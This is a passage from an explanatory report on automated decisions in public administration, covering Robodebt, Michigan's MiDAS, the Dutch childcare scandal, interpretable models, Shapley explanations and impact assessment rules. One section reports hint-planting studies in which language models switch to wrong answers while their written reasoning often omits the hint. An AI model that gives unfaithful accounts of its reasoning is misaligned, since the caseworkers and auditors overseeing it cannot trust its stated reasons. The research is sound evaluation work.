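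Those measures would have helped claimants, and experts might have caught the averaging earlier. But the scheme ran for another two and a half years after Glenn examined the rules. Some of the less famous recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme address the gaps better. It recommended that departments attach any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation to the papers that go to Cabinet ministers. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance rulings on social security, and that departments bring significant rulings to the attention of their heads. Finally, it recommended that public servants have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations.

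The government accepted the recommendations in full or in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but the general law on automation has been slow to follow. A public consultation closed in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. In July 2026 ministers announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, as set out in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. By early November the department had not given a date for a draft, Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reported. The Ombudsman had meanwhile called the tool that assesses older people for home care a "black box", according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*.

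Kate Chaney, an independent MP, has tried to move faster with her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which would require agencies to tell people where they use automated decisions and to let a human override the high-risk ones. It would also generally forbid agencies to automate discretionary judgements, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). But the government's own 2026 bill on disability insurance lets computer systems make decisions that involve discretion, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* explains.

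OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts federal bills, advises that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision under that legislation. Officials who ask for new legislation must work out early whether their plans need such authority and, if so, consult the Attorney-General's Department. The rule is sensible, but it would probably not have caught Robodebt, because its designers went ahead without asking Parliament to change the law.

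### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but its accusations were more serious. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which private contractors had helped build. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported, and could find a person guilty of fraud without human involvement. The federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), at a stage when it had to take the claimants' allegations as true.

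Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. A man who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks and then lost his job would seem to have earned about $460 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks. If he truthfully reported no income for the last seven weeks, his report conflicted with that figure. The software then sent a questionnaire to his online account, which he might have had no reason to open since his benefits ended. He was asked whether he had intentionally given false information but was not told why he was suspected. If he failed to reply within ten days, the software treated his silence as grounds for finding fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from his wages and tax refunds.

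The agency later reviewed its own decisions. It started with 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone, and found 93 per cent of them wrong. By the time it finished in 2017, it had checked 40,195 such findings from October 2013 to August 2015, and about 34,000 (85 per cent) were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44 per cent of those findings were wrong. These figures come from the agency rather than an outside auditor, but it had little reason to exaggerate its own errors. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

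For the claimant, the opacity was mostly careless secrecy, since the agency had the figures behind its suspicion but did not show them. Responsibility was also divided, and claimants sued both agency staff and the companies that had worked on the system. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the system was too complex to follow. A programmer could have explained the steps in a few minutes, and a lawyer could then have pointed out that failing to answer a message is not fraud.

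### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to assess applications for childcare benefit, which the state paid to parents in advance. Officials supplied examples of past applications they considered correct or incorrect, and the software worked out which recorded facts tended to go with the incorrect ones. It then gave each new application a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. People called the model self-learning because its weights came from the examples and could change as it received new ones. Such a model can repeat its own mistakes. If staff check one kind of family more closely, they will find more errors there, and if those findings are added to the examples, the model will give similar families higher scores and staff will examine more of them.

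Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that caseworkers had to review the selected files by hand but were not told why the model had scored a file as high risk. With no particular fact to check, an official may search the whole file until they find a problem, and most files have a missing signature or an odd date somewhere.

In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and judged the practice unlawful and discriminatory. It could reach that conclusion from a list of the model's inputs, which the tax authority had held all along, without explaining how the model had calculated any particular family's score.

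Officials used the scores to choose whom to examine, but the ruinous debts came from their all-or-nothing reading of the law. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. Many parents also came under suspicion without the use of the model, because investigators had targeted everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

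Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The public did not see that advice until 2020. In December of that year *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report, criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month.

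### How much was due to complexity

A rough test is to ask what would have changed if each system had been replaced with one that any official could read. Nothing would have changed with Robodebt, because officials could already read it. Its failures were legal and managerial, and secrecy kept them going. The result is similar for MiDAS, though bad notices and automatic penalties caused more of the harm there, and there is less evidence of deliberate concealment.

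In the Netherlands a readable model would have made some difference. Caseworkers could have seen that nationality had raised a family's score, which would have given them something definite to check, and one of them might have objected. But the tax authority could have achieved part of this with its existing model by giving staff the list of indicators. A readable model would not have changed the repayment rule or the blacked-out files. Complexity may have contributed to how officials chose some families, but it does not explain how they treated those families afterwards.

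Nobody can express these judgements as percentages, because the causes depended on one another. In the Netherlands, harsh law made the consequences of wrongful suspicion severe, and in Australia, concealment allowed an unlawful rule to harm people for years.

The three cases may also make complexity look less important than it is. All of them became scandals partly because outsiders could work out what had gone wrong, and the errors in Robodebt and MiDAS followed a pattern that anyone with irregular pay could recognise. A fault in a complex model might harm people with nothing obvious in common, each of whom would assume they had been unlucky. According to iTnews, the Royal Commission was also concerned that more sophisticated AI could do harm faster and on a larger scale, and that investigators would find it harder to find the source of a failure.

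## Choosing a model whose workings can be checked

When an agency chooses a model, it also decides how hard the model's mistakes will be to find. An agency that wants software to learn from past cases can either pick a model that people can read or pick a more complex one and use a second program to explain its results.

### Models people can read

A points score adds up a few whole numbers and is about the simplest model that can learn from data. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives an example that estimates the chance that someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. Everyone starts at zero, which means a risk of 26.9 per cent. Being 18 to 24 on release adds a point, which alone would raise the risk to 50 per cent, and being 40 or over subtracts one, which alone would lower it to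 11.9 per cent. Previous arrests add more points. A judge can work out the score on paper and see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current offence. COMPAS, the commercial tool that American courts use, leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that.

A short list of rules is just as easy to follow. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

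The rules look like something a police sergeant might have made up, but a program found them by searching for the list with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of past cases the list gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty for complexity. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that rule corrects at least one in every hundred cases. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the program uses mathematical shortcuts to rule most out.

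An additive model can capture more detail. It learns a separate curve for each recorded fact, reads off the height of each curve for the person concerned, and adds the heights together:

$$\text{score} = \text{base} + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{income}) + f_3(\text{months in work}) + \dots$$

A caseworker can see from the income curve where predicted risk rises. Because the curves can bend, the model can also represent risk that rises with income up to some level and then falls, which a single weight cannot do.

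### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

Rudin objects to explaining a complex model mainly because the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, the agency could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a claimant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

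An explanation can predict the model's results correctly and still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple approximation of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation could reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS did not.

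Complexity also gives people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A defendant who can see a three-rule list can check her own age and record against it. Busuioc also recommends that public bodies prefer readable models, because administrators need to understand a system to supervise it or answer for it.

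Matching COMPAS does not show that three rules can match the best learned model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it was secret rather than too complex to understand. Rudin does cite other studies in which readable models predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods.

A readable model can still be a bad one. Many people would object to a rule that predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, though they could at least see what the rule does. Amsterdam tried a readable model on welfare applications and still had fairness problems. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that supposedly readable models can even make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes.

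### How much accuracy readability costs

Most agency records are tabular, with one row for each case. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate on data like these. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods they tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading the results, then finding and correcting faults in the data.

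Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

A larger and more recent comparison is less favourable. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented realistic prediction tasks. They rank methods with Elo scores, which chess players also use. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win on about ten datasets for every one it loses. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on a new model, reproduces the October 2026 rankings of 99 methods, including these four:

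| Method | Can people read it? | Elo score | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 949 | 34.6% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model | Yes | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees | No | 1,368 | 17.7% |
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained neural network | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |

On these scores, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about 70 per cent of datasets, though the average gap is small. Kumo-Tabular should beat the additive model almost every time. It belongs to a new family of networks trained in advance on many other tables. To make a prediction, such a network takes as input the new case and past cases whose outcomes are known. These networks have weakened Rudin's claim, which was reasonable when the main rivals were collections of decision trees.

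The gaps in the table are relative, so a gap of 20 per cent could mean errors of 0.10 and 0.08. The benchmark also leaves out data that change over time, and benefits data change whenever the law or the economy does. Mislabelled past cases can spoil the new networks' predictions without anyone noticing. An auditor who wanted to reproduce a decision would need the same past cases as well as the model. Even TabAbax, which is small, has about 29 million internal numbers.

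An agency should therefore measure how much accuracy it would lose on its own task by using a model people can read. *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for Danish college admissions. It tested how often each method ranked a student who went on to finish a degree above one who did not. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, did so for 69.6 per cent of pairs, and logistic regression, which people can read, did so for 68.5 per cent. Ranking students by their average grade and chosen programme reached at most 64.6 per cent. Most of the improvement over that ranking came from using any learned model at all, and the transformer added about one correct pair in a hundred over logistic regression.

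Agencies will have to try several readable methods too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two groups, such as eligible and ineligible, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would perform best.

### When a task needs a complex model

Agencies also receive scanned letters, photographs and recorded phone calls, and a short list of rules can't be used to read handwriting. Rudin accepts that neural networks are much more accurate with images, though she thinks developers can make them somewhat easier to interpret.

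Readable models can also perform poorly on tabular data. An additive model works out the effect of each fact separately, so it predicts less well when a fact matters only in combination with several others. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this as the trade-off for additive models' readability. A complex model can learn such combinations, but *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a survey of the field, adds that it needs enough varied data to do so.

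These are good reasons to use a complex model for part of a job, but they rarely justify using one for all of it. For example, an agency could have a neural network read the wage on a scanned payslip, then show the figure to the claimant and apply a fixed rule to it. The network's workings would still be opaque, but anyone with the payslip could check the figure. A prediction about someone's future cannot be checked this way, because there is no document to compare it with.

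### Dividing up a prediction

An agency that uses a complex model to score people will probably want to know which facts raised a particular score. The most common tools for this use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. The tools treat the recorded facts about a person as the members, and the difference between that person's score and the average score as the winnings.

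Suppose a model estimates the risk that a claim contains an error. The estimate is 0.10 with no information about the claimant, 0.30 with only fact A (say, a recent change of address), 0.20 with only fact B (say, irregular pay), and 0.60 with both.

The credit for A depends on whether it is added before or after B. Adding A first raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.30, a gain of 0.20. Adding it after B raises the estimate from 0.20 to 0.60, a gain of 0.40. A's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, 0.30. B's gains are 0.10 and 0.30, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The two values add up to the total rise of 0.50.

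With more facts, the method averages over every order in which the model could learn them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all n facts, and S is any group of them that leaves out fact i. v(S) is the model's estimate using only the facts in S, so the square brackets contain the gain from adding fact i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the facts in which exactly those in S come before i. Twenty facts form more than a million groups, so the software often has to estimate the answer from a sample.

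For a linear model, the formula reduces to the fact's weight multiplied by the difference between this person's figure and the average. Anyone who has the weights can calculate this without special software.

Shapley values describe the model, which may be wrong about the world. A value of 0.30 for a change of address does not mean that moving house causes errors in claims. Nor would the estimate necessarily fall by 0.30 without that fact. In the example, removing A while keeping B lowers the estimate from 0.60 to 0.20, a drop of 0.40. Someone who wants to know what would change the result needs a counterfactual explanation instead.

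A list of the facts that influenced a decision is also not a legal reason for it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) used software to check the agency's explanations for 50 disputed food assistance decisions in California against the state's rules. Some explanations looked complete to a reader but did not meet the legal requirements. Shapley values would not have revealed this, because they contain no information about what the law allows.

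### Why explanations disagree

Most models cannot run with a missing value, so the software fills the gap with values from other people, and the result depends on which people it uses. Suppose a model uses postcodes and ignores nationality. If the software fills in a missing postcode from all claimants, nationality scores zero. If it uses only claimants of the same nationality, and they tend to live in certain postcodes, nationality gets a score above or below zero. Both calculations are correct, but an agency accused of discrimination would prefer to publish the one in which nationality scores zero.

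Krishna and colleagues measured how far six popular methods disagree. In one test, they trained a neural network on seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk. They used each method to rank the seven facts by importance for individual defendants. For ten of the 15 possible pairs of methods, there were several defendants for whom the facts that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other.

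The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 84 per cent of whom had met disagreements between explanations in their own work. The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these conflicts are less alarming than they look, because the methods measure different things. Some measure how much the score would move if a fact changed very slightly, while Shapley values compare the person with an average, so the results need not match. A better sign of a fault is one method giving different rankings when run twice with the same settings. This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help a claimant who receives only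 one list and doesn't know another was possible.

Changing the model can also change the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made identical predictions, using Shapley values to explain them all. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons, the two explanations ranked the facts in substantially different orders. In the paper's example, two models both rate a defendant as high risk, but one explanation gives most weight to previous convictions and the other to age. The reason a defendant hears may therefore depend on which software the court bought. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since two models can reach the same yes-or-no answer from different probabilities.

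### Reasons from language models

A language model can generate an explanation in ordinary sentences, but the reasons in it may not be the real ones, so it is not a reliable substitute for this arithmetic. The model produces the explanation like any other text, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and has no separate record of its earlier calculations to look up.

Newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is better evidence because it becomes part of the model's input and can influence the answer. However, something in the file can also influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

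Researchers test for this by planting hints. *CRoS* (2026) describes one careful version of the test. The researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases in which the model switches to the wrong answer, they measure how often its reasoning mentions the hint's influence. If the model switches 100 answers and its reasoning mentions the hint's influence in 60 of them, its faithfulness score is 60 per cent.

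In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. Scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Scores also varied with the type of hint. When the hint encouraged a model to agree with its user, the model's reasoning mentioned the influence only 53.9 per cent of the time. A caseworker who writes "this looks like fraud to me" could influence a benefits system in the same way.

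Faithfulness can also depend on whether the hint is helpful. Young describes a 2025 experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to the model DeepSeek-R1. Its reasoning mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

A model's final answer usually reveals less than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. An agency that saved only the final answers would lose most of the evidence that hints had influenced them.

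These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of scoring the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The questions also came from exams, so a model that scored 90 per cent on them may not be as faithful about a housing claim.

Written reasoning is still useful, but mainly as evidence against a decision. If it mentions the claimant's nationality, the agency has good grounds to investigate, but nationality may have affected the answer even when the reasoning doesn't mention it.

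### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a network did by examining its internal numbers. In one method, called probing, they train a small program to detect whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information. Young mentions research that uses probes to look for signs of an answer's correctness that are missing from the model's written reasoning. An auditor could use a probe to check whether a network had inferred an applicant's nationality from her name, even though the agency had deleted the nationality field.

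A network can contain information without using it, so researchers also change the internal numbers that seem to represent nationality and see whether the answer changes. If the network then stops recommending an investigation, they have good evidence that nationality mattered in that case. Researchers can test the network's written reasoning in a similar way, by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the part they removed or changed.

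This is stronger evidence than anything the model writes about itself, but it is not a full explanation. Researchers have to suspect nationality before they can test for it. If they find no effect, they may have changed the wrong numbers. They cannot yet list everything that contributed to one answer from a large language model and show that the list is complete. They also need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell their models as an online service do not usually provide.

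An agency can often learn more by changing details in a claim and comparing the model's answers than by examining the model's internals. It could run the same claim 100 times with a Dutch name and 100 times with a Turkish one, since a language model may answer differently each time. If the model recommended an investigation 20 times for the Dutch name and 60 times for the Turkish one, the agency wouldn't need a probe to see that the name affected the recommendations.

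### Questions to put to a supplier

Rudin proposes banning inscrutable or secret models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A milder proposal would require companies that introduce such models to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A public buyer can ask for that figure before signing a contract, without waiting for a law.

1. How accurate is the best readable model you have tried on our records? The supplier should test both models on recent cases that neither has learned from, and report the difference as a number of people wrongly accused or wrongly missed. If it has not tried a readable model, it cannot know that the complex one is necessary.

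2. Which steps need the complex model? The agency may need it only to read documents or to choose files for checking.

3. Who will use each explanation, and what for? Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, found that most proposed explanation methods had no clear use or intended user. An engineer looking for a fault needs different information from a caseworker deciding which document to request.

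4. How do you calculate the explanations, and whom do you compare each person with? The contract should settle this before there is a disputed case, so that nobody can pick the most convenient method afterwards.

5. What will you keep from each case? The agency needs the exact version of the model and everything the model received. For a language model, it should also get the full written reasoning, because a summary may leave out the part that matters.

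6. Can we run our own tests on the version that handles real cases? Auditors and courts will need the same access, and the supplier should warn the agency before it changes the model.

7. Who pays when the model is wrong? Rudin points out that a prisoner could spend extra years in jail because of a typing error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

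## Assessing a system's effects before it is used

An impact assessment is a documented review, made before anyone uses a system, of whom the system may harm and what safeguards it needs. It focuses on the people whose cases the system will affect, while a buyer's questions to a supplier are mostly about the model. Canada has required an assessment for most new federal decision systems since April 2020. Its version is easier to study than most because departments have to publish their answers.

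### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets management rules for federal departments. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a named senior official, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for each assessment. The official's team must consult the department's lawyers while the project is still an idea. The team answers an online questionnaire when design begins and again just before launch, then publishes the second set of answers. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system changes.

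The directive applies to about 97 institutions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers far more than machine learning, including any system that assists or replaces an official's judgement at any point in a decision, even if a person makes the final one. It also covers pilots that affect real clients, but not systems that only carry out calculations or apply plain legal criteria, such as a minimum age. The guide lists matching data from several sources as something the directive covers, though a department with a scheme like Robodebt might argue that averaging is just a calculation. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that created it, so it could copy the Dutch childcare model without having to assess it.

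The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards, and the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) sets out the current wording. The team must state whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it is hard to explain, and whether any of its inputs could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race. Other questions cover how long the effects of a decision could last, whether they are reversible, and what happens to people the system wrongly picks out or overlooks. The team must also say whether it considered doing the job without automation and consulted the clients the system will affect most.

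One question would have required Robodebt's designers to say whether the project needed new legal authority, and why they thought so. They could have answered "no", as they in effect did, but they would have had to publish that answer with a reason, and any welfare lawyer could then have challenged it.

### Scoring an invented system

Each answer earns points. According to the World Privacy Forum (2024), the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, so the score depends on policy choices as well as facts.

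Suppose a department wants to buy a machine-learning model that scores disability benefit claims for the risk of overpayment. Staff will review the claims with the highest scores and may stop the payments. The vendor keeps the model's method secret, and the model uses records from several agencies. The maximum scores below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and the scores assigned to this system are invented.

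| Risk area | Maximum | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 12 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| **Raw impact score** | **169** | **98** |

The benefit model's raw score is 98 out of 169, or 58 per cent, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". The tool has four levels: Level I runs up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV from 76 upwards.

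The safeguards can change that. They are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80 per cent of these (62 points) may deduct 15 per cent from its raw score. The benefit model's score then falls to

$$98 \times 0.85 = 83.3, \qquad \frac{83.3}{169} \approx 49\%$$

which puts it at Level II. With 61 points for safeguards it would have stayed at Level III. The deduction can lower the level of any system that is less than about eight percentage points into Level III, or about twelve into Level IV.

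Replacing the secret model with one that anyone could read would do less. If that cut the algorithm score from 12 to 3, the raw score would be 89, or 53 per cent, and the system would stay at Level III. The algorithm area is worth only 15 of the 169 points, while questions about data are worth 55. This weighting is defensible, given how little complexity had to do with Robodebt or MiDAS, but it gives departments little reason to choose a readable model.

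Two features of the scoring are harder to defend. At the design stage, many of the questions about safeguards are about what the department will do, so it can earn the deduction with promises. It has to answer again before launch, when the questions cover what it has done, but by then it has planned, staffed and perhaps bought the system on the basis of the lower level. The Secretariat also tells teams to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question, so a department that has not looked into a risk can get a better result than one that looked and found something.

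Published scores are also hard to compare because the tool has changed. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that handles unemployment insurance claims give it 30 points and Level I. Another set of results, for a system that also works on recalculating such claims, gives it 27 points but Level II.

### What each level requires

The level determines what the department must do next. These are some of the duties in the 2023 text of the directive:

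| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who review the system | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Who may make the final decision | The system | The system | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with checks that staff took them |
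| Who must approve the launch | Nobody | Nobody | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

For the lowest-risk systems, the department only has to publish a general explanation of common results, but for riskier ones it must explain each refusal to the person it refused.

Most of the practical difference is between Levels II and III. At Level II, the department in the example could let the software stop someone's disability payments without a human decision, and the launch would not need senior approval. A single point awarded for safeguards could therefore determine whether a person has to be involved.

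No score on the questionnaire is high enough to stop a project, but a system at Level IV needs ministers' approval.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing among the changes. An earlier draft, its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have required departments to record complaints and the occasions when staff overruled the system, and to use those records to find faults. It would also have required the outside experts to review the assessment as well as the software.

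### The visa triage system

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses software to sort visitor visa applications from people overseas. The software can find an applicant eligible, but an officer still checks whether the person is admissible to Canada. When the department extended the software to all overseas applications, it said the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications" (IRCC, 2022). Officers do not see the rules the software uses to sort applications.

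On paper, this system is close to exemplary. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the department's published assessment with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The assessment put the system at Level II and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The model is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that a person can follow. Reviewers from the National Research Council, a federal research body, praised its transparency and suggested also trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

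Applicants got little benefit from this. One Reddit user described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a layover of about four hours because his finances were "insufficient", although he had reported C$1,500 for the stay. The user asked whether that was too little. Others compared waiting times, which one person said had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, or wondered whether an American visa would help. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused feared that a second refusal would count against them later.

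Das and colleagues argue that the assessment misses three things: applicants cannot see how officers judge them, their nationality affects how they experience the system, and waiting is itself a harm. They partly blame the form, because only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long answer. The assessment also mentions many documents that the public cannot read, such as the procedures for testing bias.

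The Reddit evidence does not fully support the argument based on it. The researchers collected 3,227 posts, but only about 5 per cent fell into the groups they linked to visitor visas, and people who post about their visas are probably more worried than those who don't. Officers made the refusals, so the posts show that Canadian visa decisions are opaque but reveal much less about the sorting software. The point about waiting is stronger. Software that speeds up simple applications does nothing for difficult ones, and a department that measures its average processing time may not notice this. A question in the 2025 questionnaire about whether people could be harmed by *not* being subject to the tool could identify this problem.

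The department published its assessment on 21 January 2022, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question in Parliament. It announced the extension to all overseas applicants three days later, which gave outsiders no real chance to object. Because this was an extension, the software had already been sorting some people's applications. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page dates the outside review to 2018, before the directive existed, and warns that the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

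### The European Union's version

The European Union's AI Act does without scores. It lists uses that count as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system for most of them. The assessment must describe:

- the process in which the body will use the system, and for how long and how often
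- the kinds of people it is likely to affect, and the specific harms they could suffer
- how staff will oversee it, which Article 14 also governs
- what the body will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The body must then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI, but it need not wait for approval. If the case is similar, it may reuse an assessment that the supplier or somebody else has already made, which saves work but encourages copying. A summary of the findings goes into an EU database, though the public cannot see the entries for policing and migration.

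Unlike Canada's directive, the Act uses a definition of AI that is meant to exclude software that only follows rules written entirely by people. Article 27 would therefore probably not require an assessment for a scheme like Robodebt, and might not for MiDAS, even though it would require one for a complex model that did much less damage.

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain practices have applied since 2 February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, including Article 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved most of them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities may have longer for systems they already use, because Article 111 of the Act as passed in 2024 gives suppliers and users of such systems until 2 August 2030 to comply. The 2026 regulation changed other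 dates, so an agency should check the amended article before relying on the 2030 date.

A family whose benefits depend on an older model could have to wait until 2030 for protections that Parliament and the member states agreed on in 2024.

### The United States' version

American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. AI counts as "high-impact" under the memo when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers its purpose, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and its costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the remaining risk. The agency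 must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the memo's minimum practices.

A signature makes one official answerable for the system. Telling an agency to stop is also clearer than anything in Canada's scoring.

The exceptions are wide, though. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risk overall or seriously hinder the agency's work. The term "principal basis" is also open to argument. An agency could say that a score used only to choose whom to investigate is not the basis of any decision, whereas Canada's directive clearly covers such a score. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover state agencies like those involved in the Arkansas and Michigan failures.

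### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what these rules require, and more, before any of them applied to it. The city wanted software to identify welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud, which its caseworkers did using their own judgement. It hoped to investigate fewer people and be right about them more often. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the project in MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025).

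The model, Smart Check, was an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of additive model whose curves a caseworker can read. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had applied for benefits before. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. It took advice from outside consultants, academics and a council that represents welfare recipients.

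When the team tested the model on past cases, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The team corrected this by reweighting the training data. Suppose, for example, that past investigations found problems in 300 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 250 of 500 foreign ones. A model trained on those cases will learn to treat characteristics common among foreigners as signs of a problem. The overall rate is 550 in 1,500, or about 37 per cent. Counting each foreign case with a problem as 0.73 of a case and each one without as 1.27 lowers the foreign rate from 50 to 37 per cent. Similar weights raise the Dutch rate from 30 to 37 per cent, so nationality no longer predicts the result in the training data.

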